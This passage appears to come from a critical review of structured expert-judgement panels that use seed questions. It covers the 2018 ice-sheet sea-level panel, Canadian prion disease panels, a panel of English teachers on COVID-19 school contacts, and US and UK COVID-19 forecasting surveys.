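The supplement gives scores for the 20 experts who remained. Statistical accuracy ranged from 0.000000014 to 0.52, while information scores on the seeds varied by less than a factor of three. Eight experts, six from Washington and two from London, scored above the cut-off of 0.01. Cooke notes in *Iceman Cometh*, a commentary in the magazine Resources, that about 40 percent of experts pass this cut-off in comparable studies, the same share as here.

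The supplement does not list how many seeds each expert missed, but readers can work it out from the expert's score, because only certain patterns of hits and misses produce a given score. An expert whose probabilities were exactly right would have, on average, 1.6 of the 16 true answers outside their 90 percent ranges.

| Expert | Statistical accuracy | True answers outside the 90 percent ranges | Weight, % |
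|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.40 | 4 | 30 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 1 | 28 |
| 8 | 0.15 | 4 | 11 |
| 12 | 0.09 | 5 | 9 |
| 27 | 0.09 | 5 | 8 |
| 9 | 0.09 | 5 | 7 |
| 24 | 0.04 | 6 | 4 |
| 6 | 0.03 | 3 or 6 | 3 |

Expert 14 missed four answers but received the largest weight because their ranges were narrower than expert 3's. Most of the others who passed were clearly overconfident. The lowest-scoring expert must have missed about 12 of the 16 answers, so it is reasonable to give that person less influence on any question about ice.

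Equal weighting did better on the seed questions than its score suggests. Weighting all 20 experts equally gave a statistical accuracy of 0.13, against 0.63 for performance weighting. The lower score reflects 90 percent ranges that contained all 16 true answers, with 11 answers on one side of the median and five on the other. Performance weighting missed one answer, but its ranges were narrower and the answers were split more evenly around its median. A planner who mainly wants to avoid surprises might reasonably prefer equal weighting.

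Bamber and colleagues chose the cut-off partly to keep experts from both workshops. At 0.05, the threshold that Hanea and Nane mention, only one European expert would have remained. When the analysts let the software optimise the cut-off, it rose to 0.399 and left only experts 3 and 14. The table's scores for this optimised combination are identical to those of expert 3 alone, so either the match is a coincidence or the table describes only expert 3's judgement.

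### How the weights changed the estimates

The supplement compares equal weighting of all 20 experts with optimised weighting, assuming the processes are independent. The figures are 95th percentiles at 5°C, in centimetres, and exclude the baseline rate.

| Ice sheet | 2100, equal | 2100, optimised | 2300, equal | 2300, optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenland | 76 | 69 | 397 | 311 |
| West Antarctica | 106 | 65 | 397 | 337 |
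| East Antarctica | 62 | 31 | 432 | 122 |
| All three | 177 | 130 | 936 | 663 |

The weights lowered the high-end total for 2100 by 47 cm. They hardly changed Greenland's estimate for that year, but they halved East Antarctica's and reduced its estimate for 2300 by more than two-thirds. East Antarctica contributed nothing to sea level in the baseline decade, and a large contribution would require its ice to behave very differently from anything satellites have recorded. The seed questions therefore had the most effect on estimates for the ice sheet where measured answers were probably the poorest guide.

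The panel's published estimates allow for dependence, so they can't be compared directly with these figures. Averages can still be compared roughly, because dependence between the parts of a sum does not change the sum's average. For 2100 at 5°C, the average was 86 cm when all 20 experts were weighted equally, 63 cm when only the eight who passed were weighted equally, and 59 cm when those eight were weighted by performance. Most of the reduction came from excluding the other 12 experts, and the exact weights of the eight mattered little.

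Working backwards from these figures gives an average expectation of about 100 cm for the 12 excluded experts, compared with 63 cm for the eight who passed. For 2300, the averages were about 530 cm and 316 cm. In this panel, experts who did poorly on the seed questions expected much more ice loss.

The briefing note describes a similar pattern in an earlier panel of nine experts, who considered 3°C of warming by 2100. Equal weighting gave a median of 58 cm, and performance weighting, which kept two of the experts, gave 31 cm. Performance weighting had also lowered the high-end estimate for Greenland in the 2012 survey.

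Overconfident experts may also overestimate the danger, in which case the seeds corrected an error. Or seeds based on recent measurements may favour experts who expect the ice to keep behaving as it has. Both explanations fit the scores. The organisers could have tested the second explanation by checking whether the excluded experts had overestimated ice loss on the seeds or had given ranges that were too narrow in both directions.

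The briefing note may also have influenced the answers. Before giving any estimates, the 2018 experts learned from it that restricting an earlier panel to its statistically accurate members had sharply reduced the predicted rise. The note also named the processes whose extremes those members had linked. Anyone hoping for a large weight could have taken this as a hint, although following it would not have improved their score on the seed questions.

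The choice of cut-off made little difference to the estimates for 2100 but a large difference to those for later dates. The next table gives 95th percentiles at 5°C with dependence included, again in centimetres and without the baseline. The optimised figures are for the American panel, which included both top experts.

| Target | Optimised weighting | Performance weighting of eight | Equal weighting of eight |
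|---|---|---|---|
| All ice sheets, 2100 | 157 | 170 | 179 |
| All ice sheets, 2200 | 505 | 735 | 844 |
| All ice sheets, 2300 | 750 | 966 | 1,070 |
| East Antarctica, 2300 | 105 | 498 | 632 |

Performance weighting of the eight experts and optimised weighting had almost the same combined score on the seed questions, 0.48 and 0.49, yet their high-end estimates for 2200 are 2.3 metres apart. The supplement calls the differences in the predictions "modest", which is fair for 2100 but not for the later dates. Bamber and colleagues had sensible reasons for preferring the larger group, such as wider representation, but the upper limit of 7.5 metres in 2200 depends heavily on that choice.

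### Leaving out one seed at a time

Bamber and colleagues checked the weights by removing one seed question at a time and recalculating the combination of experts who passed. The combination's statistical accuracy was 0.63 with all 16 seeds and stayed between 0.29 and 0.66 when one was removed. They also measured how far the combined distributions moved, on a scale where zero means no change. The shifts on the seed questions were between 0.04 and 0.15, much smaller than the differences between experts. In the supplement, they describe the scores as "extremely robust".

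The shifts were larger across all the questions, targets included, ranging from 0.10 to 0.38. Removing any one of three seeds moved the distributions by 0.38, slightly more than the 0.35 from removing expert 14, who had the largest weight. The supplement does not convert these shifts to centimetres of sea level, so a planner cannot tell whether a different set of 15 questions would have changed how high to build a sea wall.

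The test can still reveal when a result depends on one badly worded question or one lucky answer, but it cannot show that the seeds as a whole are relevant. Suppose the organisers had asked 16 questions about the flow of European rivers. Some experts would have stated their uncertainty better than others, and leaving out one question would hardly have changed the ranking. The weights would have passed the test just as well, even if skill with rivers had nothing to do with skill in forecasting ice.

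A stronger check would remove whole groups of questions. If experts who scored well on Greenland's surface melt also scored well on the movement of Antarctic glaciers, that would be some evidence that the skill carries over from one process and ice sheet to another. With only sixteen questions, the groups would be small, and they would all still describe ice in the recent past. Cross-validation, which Cooke and others have carried out on many panels, has the same limit because it also checks seed questions against other seed questions.

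### The IPCC's use of the panel, and later evidence

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change used the study in its Sixth Assessment Report in 2021, but not in the main projections, which cover processes that scientists can model with at least medium confidence. It used the experts' estimates, together with a model that includes ice-cliff instability, in separate projections for processes in which it had low confidence.

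*Global mean sea level likely higher than present during the Holocene*, a study of past sea level, quotes both medium-confidence and low-confidence projections from the IPCC. The medium-confidence projections, counting all causes, are a rise of 44 cm under low emissions and 68 cm under fairly high emissions. The low-confidence projection for very high emissions has an 83rd percentile of 161 cm. Bamber and colleagues had combined their panel's results with other causes of sea-level rise and obtained an 83rd percentile of 174 cm for 2100 at 5°C of warming, measured from a slightly earlier starting date.

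The IPCC's treatment of the panel's estimates seems right, given what the seed questions could establish. Good scores on those questions were a reason to take the panel's ranges seriously, and the IPCC drew on those ranges when it warned about high outcomes. But good scores could not make the underlying process well understood, and the estimates remained in the low-confidence category.

The panel and the ice-cliff model also aren't independent sources. Rob DeConto, who led the best-known simulations of ice-cliff instability, was one of the 13 experts in Washington. Bamber and colleagues think the panel's high estimates probably reflect recent research on this process, among other things. The panel may agree with the model partly because the experts had read about it.

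The model's projections have since fallen. The first simulation with ice-cliff instability, in 2016, projected that Antarctica would add 105 cm to sea level by 2100. Bamber and colleagues reported in 2022 that newer simulations gave a 95th percentile of 60 cm. The experts met in early 2018, when the higher figure was current, but they did not fully accept it. Their Antarctic estimates fell between projections with and without ice-cliff instability, and their medians were closer to the projections without it. Nobody has asked them whether they would now lower their upper limits, so it is unclear how much those limits depended on the 2016 figure.

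Kurowicka and colleagues reanalysed the panel's answers in 2024 with a more detailed model of how the processes depend on each other. They found that including these links thickens the upper tail of the sea-level estimates. The reanalysis improves the calculation but adds no evidence about the ice, because it uses the same answers and 16 seed questions from 2018. A new survey would be more informative, though two groups of experts can agree simply because they know the same research. *Estimating global mean sea-level rise and its uncertainties by 2100 and 2300* (Shaw and Horton, 2020) provides the data from a later expert assessment, and any agreement between that assessment and the 2018 panel could have the same cause.

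Observations are as yet only a weak test of the panel's estimates. Satellite measurements indicate that the two ice sheets together added about 1.1 mm a year to sea level on average between 2002 and 2022. At that pace they would add 5.5 cm between 2000 and 2050, about half the panel's medians for 2050 but well inside its 90 percent ranges. To reach the medians, the ice sheets would have to lose mass considerably faster from now on, as most glaciologists expect them to in a warming climate.

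The first target date is 2050, and the outcome then will be better evidence about ordinary melting and discharge than about a collapse. If the organisers had added targets for 2020 and 2025, they could already have checked whether the eight experts who passed made better forecasts than the 12 they excluded.

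## Prion disease and COVID-19 in schools: infection panels with seed questions

Epidemics move much faster than ice sheets, so an infection panel may find out within months whether some of its answers were right, but it also has less time to prepare. Aspinall and Cooke took part in two Canadian panels on prion disease, in 2008 and 2009, and in a panel of English primary school staff in the first months of COVID-19. The prion specialists had to judge biology that nobody yet understood, while the school staff had to judge only what happened in their schools.

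### Two prion panels, a year apart

Prions are misfolded proteins that make normal copies of the same protein misfold too, and they cause fatal brain diseases. People could get one of these diseases, variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (vCJD), by eating meat from cattle with BSE, or mad cow disease. Doctors had recognised about 218 cases since 1996, but many more people might have been infected without symptoms. By 2004 researchers had confirmed that a blood transfusion could pass it on, and no validated test could detect it quickly in donated blood. Blood services had to choose their precautions without knowing how many donors were infected, or how soon after infection a donor's blood became dangerous.

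These were two of the seven target questions in *Expert judgement and re-elicitation for prion disease risk uncertainties* (Tyshenko, ElSaadany and colleagues, 2012). A panel of 14 experts answered seed questions in Ottawa in March 2008, and most of them then answered the target questions. A year later, a panel of 11, including seven from the first panel, repeated the exercise.

The organisers wrote 14 seed questions and used them for both panels, so most of the second panel had seen them before. The second panel discarded two after a discussion. Letting experts remove questions from their own test is unusual, and Tyshenko and colleagues don't give a reason. They also published neither the questions nor the individual scores, so readers cannot judge how close the seeds were to the targets. Researchers had produced suitable material for seed questions by testing thousands of stored tonsils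 and appendices for prions and by infecting mice, hamsters and monkeys in laboratories. An organiser could have asked how many samples in the next tissue survey would test positive, which is close to the question of how many people were infected.

In 2008 only four experts received weight, and some of them skipped later questions, so the weighted answers on prevalence and on blood came from two people. In 2009 three experts received weight. The table gives the medians for four of the targets.

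| Target | 2008, equal | 2008, performance | 2009, equal | 2009, performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Times harder to infect a human than a cow by mouth | 1,453 | 4,923 | 672 | 1,420 |
| Chance that another prion strain dangerous to humans exists undiscovered, % | 69 | 83 | 64 | 98 |
| Share of the British population infected, 1 in | 14,000 | 164,000 | 4,980 | 6,140 |
| Months from infection until a person's blood can infect others | 35 | 107 | 43 | 38 |

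Tyshenko and colleagues think new evidence probably explains some of the changes. A month before the second panel met, British officials had reported signs of vCJD infection in a man with haemophilia who had received blood products. But new evidence should also have changed the equally weighted answers, and these moved less than the performance-weighted ones in every row and in the opposite direction in two. Much of the change probably came from the weight going to different experts.

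The difference could matter a lot to a blood service, because the performance-weighted median implied about six infected people per million donors in 2008 and about 160 in 2009. The 90 percent ranges changed much less. Both ran from roughly 1 in 1,000 or 2,000 to 1 in 500,000 or 600,000, so a service that planned for the whole range would have had less reason to change its plans. The prevalence question also quoted two published estimates, 1 in 4,225 and 1 in 550,000. Tyshenko and colleagues point out that both panels' answers fell between these estimates, but this is weak confirmation because the question had supplied them.

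Two other targets went wrong because of their wording, as some had at Kolumbo. Everyone has two copies of the prion gene, and at one position each copy codes for either methionine (M) or valine (V). Among British patients infected through food, all those whose genes doctors had tested were MM. The first panel had to give the susceptibility of MM people compared with MV people on a scale from 0 to 100 percent, so it could not answer that MM people are more susceptible. Its weighted median was 36 percent. The second panel reversed the comparison, giving the susceptibility of MV people compared with MM people, and its weighted median was 71 percent.

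Readers cannot tell from these numbers what the experts meant. Taken literally, the first answer means that MV people are almost three times as susceptible as MM people, and the second means that they are less susceptible. Tyshenko and colleagues subtract 71 from 100, get 29, and conclude that the panels gave similar answers. They also read the 71 percent for MV people as "71% less likely" to be infected, but an almost identical figure for VV people as 29 percent less likely.

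Four years after the second panel, the UK government (2013) still found "great uncertainties" about transmission through blood, despite much research. By then, the same Canadian group had used seed questions for other infections. Cooke lists panels on chronic wasting disease, a prion disease of deer, and on XMRV, a virus related to one found in mice. Some laboratories had reported XMRV in human patients, but researchers later traced those reports to laboratory contamination. Seed questions test the experts but cannot reveal that the premise of a target question is false.

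### Asking teachers about children

On 11 May 2020 the British government announced that primary schools in England, closed to most children since March, would partly reopen on 1 June. Modelling the effect on the epidemic required estimates of how much children mix at school, but data were scarce because contact surveys rarely question young children directly. In *A novel approach for evaluating contact patterns and risk mitigation strategies*, Sparks, Aspinall and colleagues (2021) asked people who watch children mix every day to estimate how much they do.

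A simple epidemic model shows why this was a sensible choice. It estimates how many people one infected person infects by multiplying three quantities:

R = c × q × d,

where c is the number of close contacts a day, q is the chance of infection at each contact, and d is the number of days for which the person is infectious. In the spring of 2020, q and d depended on a virus that scientists had known for only a few months. But c depended on children, classrooms and playgrounds. A head teacher could estimate c without knowing anything about the virus, and a virologist had no special insight into it.

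Dividing the problem this way also makes comparisons easier. If new rules cut contacts from 25 a day to 10 and leave q and d unchanged, R falls by 60 percent, whatever q and d are.

The experts were 34 volunteers from a Royal Society network of schools with an interest in science teaching. Twenty-one were heads or deputy heads, eight led departments or subjects, and five mentored other schools. Their schools were spread across England but were larger than average, with 376 pupils compared with 282 nationally. Most had science degrees, which helped them express uncertainty in percentiles. Twenty-seven completed the seed questions and received scores.

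The panel never met, although panels of this kind normally meet for one to three days. Seventeen of the experts attended an online briefing, and the rest could watch a recording. The experts sent queries by email, and the organisers interviewed six of them about their reasoning. The first answers, forecasts of how many pupils and staff would return, had arrived by 27 May, 16 days after the government's announcement. *Pupils returning to primary schools in England during 2020* (Aspinall and Scarrow, 2021) describes a related model of infections in schools that drew on risk methods from volcano crises.

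### Seven seeds

The experts answered seven seed questions. Sparks and colleagues give the wording in a supplement and describe them as tests of the experts' own subject, with answers that could be established afterwards. A professor of education checked that the questions were clear. Such questions could be written even though the virus was new, because schools regularly produce statistics that an organiser can ask teachers about. The Department for Education counts pupils, teachers and assistants every year, and during the reopening it also recorded daily attendance.

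Seven seed questions is still fewer than the ten that Cooke and Goossens recommend. The highest possible score with seven seeds is 0.68, and an expert whose probabilities were exactly right would miss an average of 0.7 answers out of seven. As with the ice-sheet panel, readers can work out from each score how many answers the expert missed.

| Expert | Statistical accuracy | True answers outside the 90 percent ranges, of seven | Share of the experts' weight, % |
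|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.18 | 2 | 30 |
| 30 | 0.14 | 0 or 3 | 17 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 2 | 15 |
| The other 24 together | 0.02 or less | up to 7 | 38 |

Expert 30's score could have come from either of two very different records. In one, all seven answers fell within the expert's ranges, six of them on the same side of the median. In the other, three answers fell outside the ranges, two at one end and one at the other. Two other experts gave ranges that missed all seven answers, and one of them missed in the same direction every time.

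Only three of the 27 teachers scored above 0.05, but Sparks and colleagues found that the teachers as a group were as strong as many other panels. They also compared the teachers with 27 medical experts on childhood diseases, more of whom had extremely low scores. Cooke advises analysts to equalise the number of seed questions before comparing panels, but Sparks and colleagues do not mention doing so.

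They set no cut-off, so every expert kept some weight. They also used what Cooke calls item weights, so an expert who gave a wide range on one question lost influence on that question only. The shares in the table are therefore overall figures. The combined answers had a statistical accuracy of 0.53, better than any individual's, but this was measured on the same seven seed questions that had set the weights. The article includes no equally weighted estimates, so readers cannot see how much the seed questions changed the results.

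### Weighting schools as well as judges

The members of the earlier panels all estimated the same quantities, such as the sea level in 2100. The teachers mostly described their own schools, so their answers could differ and still be right. For example, a teacher with bigger classes may report more contacts.

Performance weighting therefore favoured certain schools as well as certain judges. Three experts held 62 percent of the weight, so the estimates for England depend heavily on what happened in three schools. With weights this uneven, the 27 schools provide about as much information about the national average as six or seven equally weighted ones. Sparks and colleagues compare their panel to an opinion poll, in which a modest sample can give an accurate picture of the country. But pollsters weight people by how well they represent the population, whereas this panel weighted teachers by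 how well they answered the seed questions. To estimate a national average, it might have been better to weight the schools equally, or by size, and use the seed scores only to decide how far to widen each teacher's ranges.

Sparks and colleagues recognised part of the problem, namely that their first combined distributions mixed real differences between schools with estimation errors. They judged these distributions unsuitable for epidemic models and built new ones. For each group of people, they took a teacher's median for a typical person and added the teacher's figures for the individuals with the fewest and the most contacts, which they treated as the 1st and 99th percentiles. This lowered the average for the youngest children before the pandemic from 25 contacts a day to 15. The change is as large as many that weighting produced in other panels, and it came from an analysts' decision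 that no seed question tested.

The recommended estimates are below. A contact is a face-to-face conversation of at least five minutes within 1 metre. The 90 percent ranges show variation between individuals.

| Group | Contacts a day before the pandemic | After partial reopening |
|---|---|---|
| Children up to Year 1 (about age 6) | 15 (8–35) | 8 (2–19) |
| Children in Years 2 to 6 | 18 (5–55) | 7 (1–19) |
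| Teachers and classroom assistants | 25 (4–55) | 10 (1–26) |
| Other staff | 11 (2–27) | 4 (1–11) |

Contacts fell by about 60 percent for older children and for both groups of staff. For the youngest children, they fell from 15 to 8, a reduction of 47 percent. Sparks and colleagues give the reduction as 53 percent, but that is the share that remained. The teachers attributed much of the reduction to "bubbles", small groups of children who stayed together all day. Bubbles averaged 11 to 13 children, compared with about 30 in a usual class. In interviews, teachers said the youngest were harder to keep apart because they play more freely and need comforting.

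### Checking the teachers' answers

The attendance forecasts were the easiest to check. The panel's median forecast for 1 June was that 34.5 percent of eligible pupils would attend, and the national figure was 34.4 percent. Sparks and colleagues take this as evidence that the teachers forecast well and that their schools were representative.

The other forecasts were less exact. The panel's median forecast was that 50 percent of teachers would return on 1 June, but the actual figure was 40 percent nationally and 58 percent in the panel's own schools. The panel expected 48 percent of pupils to attend on 15 June, but national attendance was still close to its 1 June level and reached 45 percent only by 2 July. The ranges allowed for errors of this size, but they were very wide, running from 16 to nearly 100 percent for teachers. Some heads had also surveyed parents before answering, which explains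 part of the panel's success.

Each school forecast its own attendance and later reported the actual figure, and the organisers had a seed score for each of the 27 experts. This gave them a rare chance to check whether experts with high seed scores forecast their own schools' attendance more accurately than those with low scores. However, Sparks and colleagues report only the combined forecasts and average outcomes.

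They compared the panel's estimates of contacts before the pandemic with earlier studies. Two surveys had found averages of about 15 contacts a day for children aged five to nine, compared with the panel's 15 and 18. Wearable sensors in four American schools gave averages between 26 and 38, though they could register people up to 3 metres apart. In a French school, sensors recorded about 300 contacts a day lasting 20 seconds or more, but only 0.2 percent of these, less than one a day, exceeded five minutes. The teachers' figures agree well with the surveys, but measurements of supposedly similar quantities differed so much that almost any estimate would have agreed with one of them.

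There was less data for checking the estimates for reopened schools, although these were the new and urgent ones. Sparks and colleagues cite a survey in which British adults' contacts fell by 74 percent during lockdown, but it covered different people under different rules. Sensors or contact diaries in a few of the panel's schools that summer would have been a much better test.

### What the teachers could not know

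The teachers' everyday experience was most useful for normal times and for arrangements their schools had just introduced. The government's next decision was about September, when every child would return and most schools would not have room for such small groups. The organisers asked 18 teachers how much contact they expected children to have then. Eight expected a level halfway between the summer's and normal, six expected the summer's level or something closer to it, and four expected something closer to normal. Sparks and colleagues counted these opinions without asking for ranges or applying weights, so the seed scores did not affect the results for the least familiar situation.

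Even for the summer, the experts were judging their own work. Heads had designed the bubbles and one-way systems, and the median estimate of how far their schools followed the guidelines was 95 percent. The organisers promised confidentiality so that nobody would feel they had to repeat the official line. Still, a head can predict attendance well and be too optimistic about how well the rules work inside the school. To detect this, an organiser would need a seed question about the experts' own performance, such as the number of contacts an observer had counted in their playground.

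The organisers also divided the problem on the assumption that the virus spread mainly through long conversations at close range. They defended the five-minute threshold by estimating that shorter contacts would add a little over 80 minutes a day to at least 125 minutes of longer ones. They accepted that fine particles in the air might also carry the virus across a poorly ventilated room. If half of all transmission happened that way and the new rules left it unchanged, a 60 percent cut in close contacts would reduce total transmission by only 30 percent. Sparks and colleagues point out that smaller classes should have reduced both kinds of transmission, but the teachers' answers could not show by how much.

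This is the main weakness of dividing a new problem into familiar parts. Organisers can write good seeds for each part, but someone still has to decide what the parts are and how they fit together, and that decision may depend on what is new about the problem. The prion panels, by contrast, asked experts directly about the unknown biology, so they did not have to rely on assumptions about it, but they had few ways to test whether the experts could judge it.

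### Panels on familiar infections

Other organisers have used a similar division for infections that scientists know well. *Using the Classical Model for source attribution of pathogen caused illnesses* (Beshearse, Nane and Havelaar) describes an American panel that judged what share of the illnesses caused by each of 33 pathogens came from food, water, animals, other people and the wider environment. *Structured expert judgement elicitation for the attribution of food commodity and pathogen* (Hanea, Smiljanic and Daughtry, 2024) describes an Australian panel that divided foodborne illness among types of food. Other researchers had already estimated the total cost at 2.44 billion Australian dollars a year, so the panel had to supply only the shares.

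Such panels have an advantage over those on new diseases, because investigators have traced many past outbreaks to their sources and an organiser can turn the results into seed questions. But while there are plenty of traced outbreaks for common germs such as salmonella, there may be hardly any for rare ones, and governments most need experts' estimates about the sources of the rare ones.

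## COVID-19 forecasting surveys without seed questions

In February 2020 the United States had confirmed only a few cases of COVID-19 and could test very few people for it, so a survey organiser had almost nothing on which to base seed questions about the American epidemic. McAndrew and Reich (2022) used no seed questions in *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*. They asked specialists for forecasts every week and weighted the specialists equally.

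McAndrew told a reporter, in an article republished by the Pulitzer Center, that one inspiration was the Good Judgment Project, whose team had won competitions in forecasting world events. That project identified its best forecasters by their track records, but nobody had a track record to consult in the first week of an epidemic.

### Thirteen weeks of forecasts

McAndrew and Reich invited 72 researchers who had spent much of their careers building or interpreting models of infectious disease. Forty-one took part in at least one of the 13 weekly surveys between mid-February and mid-May, and 15 to 22 answered each week (18.6 on average). Each survey opened on a Monday, closed the next day and typically had six questions. The organisers published the results every week and sent them to state and federal health agencies. Of the 73 questions they asked, 48 had answers that could later be measured.

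The first survey went out more than five weeks before forecasts from a prominent American model appeared on 25 March, according to the timeline in McAndrew's slides, *Aggregating Expert Opinion on COVID-19*. One question was whether the United States would have more than 100 confirmed cases by 1 April. The organisers evidently thought the answer was in doubt, but by 29 March the country had 139,061 confirmed cases.

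In most of the early surveys, experts gave the smallest possible, most likely and largest possible values. The analysts turned each expert's three values into a triangular distribution, which peaks at the most likely value and gives no probability to values below the smallest or above the largest. They then averaged the experts' probabilities. Later surveys asked for percentiles, or for the probability that the answer would fall in each of several intervals.

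### Deaths, cases and hidden infections

In mid-March, when fewer than 100 Americans had died, the pooled forecast gave a 66 percent chance of more than 100,000 deaths by the end of the year and about a 45 percent chance of more than 250,000. A model the federal government used later that month predicted 81,000. The COVID Tracking Project, which compiled state figures, counted 336,802 deaths by 31 December. The pooled medians in five surveys, from about 150,000 to just over 250,000, were all too low. Every range contained the final count, but the ranges were very wide, with a lower limit of only 6,000 in the first survey, so this is weak evidence of forecasting skill. The warning that 250,000 deaths were quite possible was more useful.

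The forecasts of confirmed cases at the end of each week are easier to judge because there were 13 of them. All 13 of the pooled 90 percent ranges contained the reported number. McAndrew and Reich think this may mean the ranges were too broad, but perfectly calibrated ranges would contain all 13 numbers about a quarter of the time.

The experts nearly failed in the fifth survey, on 16 and 17 March. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter, 2021) reports that their pooled 80 percent range for 22 March was 7,061 to 24,180 cases, while the reported number was 33,404. For 29 March, the range ended at 81,500, and the actual number was 139,061. Fifteen of the 18 modellers had given a largest possible value for that date that was too low.

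If the 90 percent range for 22 March contained the reported number, one or two experts were probably responsible. Each of 18 equally weighted experts supplies between 5 and 6 percent of the pooled probability, so a single high forecast can set the pool's upper limit. Equal weighting kept that forecast in the pool without anyone having to know beforehand that it was worth including.

The pooled medians were on average 51 percent too low in the first four surveys. In the other nine the average difference was only 2.5 percent, although that average includes the week of 22 March and errors in opposite directions cancel out. On 9 March McAndrew and Reich began telling the experts how their earlier forecasts had turned out, which may have helped. The task also became easier, because the experts were forecasting the total number of cases since the epidemic began. That total quadrupled in the week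 to 29 March, but by 20 April it was already 751,062. Someone who expected 180,000 more cases by the following Sunday, and was wrong about that increase by a fifth, would have missed the total by about 4 percent.

The experts did worst at estimating what share of all infections had been confirmed by a test, which nobody could observe. Their pooled medians in seven surveys were between 6 and 16 percent, similar to figures from models published at the time. A year later, three of four retrospective studies estimated many more infections, hundreds or thousands of times more for early March. The share detected may have been as low as 0.1 percent. McAndrew and Reich suggest that the experts may have relied on the early models, in which case their agreement with the models was not independent evidence that either was right. Checking the experts' forecasts of next week's confirmed cases would not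 have exposed the error, because an expert can predict confirmed cases well while misjudging how many infections go undetected.

### Why the pool beat most of its members

McAndrew and Reich ranked the pooled forecast against the individual forecasts on 44 questions, by the probability each had given to the outcome that occurred. The pooled forecast ranked in the top half on 36 questions (82 percent), and its average rank was better than that of any expert who had completed at least ten surveys.

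Part of this success is arithmetic. Suppose that seven experts out of ten give the true outcome a 1 percent chance and three give it 40 percent. The pool gives it the average, 12.7 percent, and beats seven of its ten members. This happens whenever many experts give almost no chance to what then occurs and a few do not, which is common when experts are overconfident. The pool cannot beat the best expert on any single question, but it can do better across many questions because the best expert keeps changing.

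McAndrew and Reich also compared the forecasts with those of a hypothetical "unskilled forecaster". For the early questions, this forecaster spread the probability evenly between the lowest and highest values that any expert had proposed. The typical expert did worse than the unskilled forecaster on weekly cases in each of the first five surveys, then better in seven of the last eight. This is an odd baseline, because one extreme answer from an expert widens the range and makes the unskilled forecaster easier to beat. A forecast that continued the previous week's growth would have been a harder test.

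Later studies compared people with working models over a longer period. In *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, researchers and volunteers forecast cases and deaths up to four weeks ahead. Two weeks ahead, their combined forecast had 11 percent less error than the combined models on cases, even though the forecasters were overconfident, but 26 percent more error on deaths. Models can calculate deaths from earlier cases, while cases depend more on what people and governments do next.

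### Experts and the public in Britain

In April 2020, Recchia and colleagues asked 140 British experts, recruited through social media, and 2,086 members of the public four questions about the end of the year. Most of the experts were statisticians or mathematical modellers, and only 19 were epidemiologists. Everyone gave a best estimate and a range that they thought had a 75 percent chance of containing the true answer.

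| By 31 December 2020 | Experts' median | Public's median | Outcome | Experts whose range contained it, % | Public, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in the UK | 30,000 | 20,000 | 75,346 | 36 | 10 |
| Infections in the UK | 4 million | 250,000 | 6.4 million | 40 | 8 |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 10 | 50 | 4.55 | 42 | 10 |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 9.5 | 40 | 11.8 | 57 | 20 |

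If the experts had been well calibrated, about 75 percent of their ranges would have contained each outcome. Among members of the public who did best on a numeracy test, only 10 to 27 percent of ranges did, far below the experts' share. Recchia and colleagues conclude that experts should treat a broader range of outcomes as plausible and tell the public how uncertain they are. They add that anyone who responds to these results by trusting untrained opinion over experts will do worse.

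The exact percentages deserve some caution, partly because only the deaths were counted. The other three outcomes rest on fatality rates that a team at Imperial College London estimated in October 2020, and the number of infections is the deaths divided by the British rate. Asking for a best estimate first also tends to produce narrow ranges, because people stay close to the number they just wrote down. But these problems could hardly explain the whole gap between 36 and 75 percent on deaths.

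The American pool had good coverage, but its individual experts could still have been overconfident. Giving equal weight to narrow ranges centred on different values can produce a wide combined range, as it did in the 2018 ice-sheet panel, where the combined ranges captured all 16 seed answers. Equal weighting can therefore correct for individual overconfidence if the experts do not all make the same mistake.

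Such a survey would probably have been a poor way to select the best experts for later questions. Of the 93 experts who answered everything, 20 caught exactly three of the four outcomes, about as many outcomes as a well-calibrated expert would be expected to catch. But the average was 1.82, and if all 93 had been equally skilled, about 19 would have caught exactly three by luck. The full results varied somewhat more than luck alone would produce. Differences in skill could explain that, but so could the links between the questions.

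### Weekly forecasts as seeds

A forecast for next Sunday can serve as a seed question once Sunday has passed. Swallow, Birrell and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in estimation, uncertainty quantification and elicitation for pandemic modelling*, note that organisers can use forecasts whose outcomes they later observe to calibrate future forecasts and rank the forecasters. Such forecasts are domain predictions, the strongest class of seed. They concern the hazard itself, and nobody can look up or remember the answer. Organisers also need no special research to write them.

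The disadvantage is that the scores arrive late. An organiser who relied on the weekly case forecasts in the American survey would have reached the recommended minimum of ten seeds on 26 April, when the country had well over 751,000 confirmed cases. Using every measurable question would have been quicker, since there were nearly four per survey, but the average expert answered only about six of the 13 surveys. Performance weights could not have affected the forecasts made in February, when people knew least about the virus.

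With weekly forecasts, as with seeds about recent ice loss, one mistaken belief can count against an expert several times. Suppose an expert underestimates how fast testing will expand, and the reported number exceeds the expert's 95th percentile four weeks in a row. Those four misses give a statistical accuracy of 0.000025, and they would keep the expert's score down even after feedback led the expert to correct the belief.

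McAndrew and Reich tested whether weighting experts by performance would have improved the pooled forecast. They found no significant gain over equal weights, because experts' accuracy in earlier surveys was a poor guide to their accuracy in later ones, even though the people, the disease and often the questions were the same.

The result is discouraging for performance weighting, but it comes from a small, noisy dataset. Experts joined and dropped out, the format changed in April, and everyone on the panel had the same profession. Real differences in skill may be easier to find in a mixed group, such as the scientists and technicians on Montserrat. McAndrew and Reich say that a full assessment would need many more questions.

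A survey during an Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo had a similar outcome. For *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time*, Munday, Rosello and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 experts up to once a month between November 2019 and March 2020. For each of several health zones, an expert distributed 20 chips, each worth 5 percent, over possible numbers of cases in the following month. The analysts used these to calculate the probability of reaching 2, 6, 10 or 20 cases. They weighted the experts equally, and their pooled forecasts did about as well as two mathematical models.

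Two Ebola experts made the best forecasts of whether a zone would have at least two cases, but a different two did best at the higher thresholds. If this difference was real, seed questions about small flare-ups would have given the most weight to the wrong experts for judging large ones. But the 15 experts gave only 40 interviews in total, and few zones reached the higher thresholds, so the difference may be due to luck.

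In January 2020 the experts gave no chance of 20 or more cases in the zone of Beni, which then reported 22. Weighting the experts differently could not have corrected that forecast, because they had all given a probability of zero.

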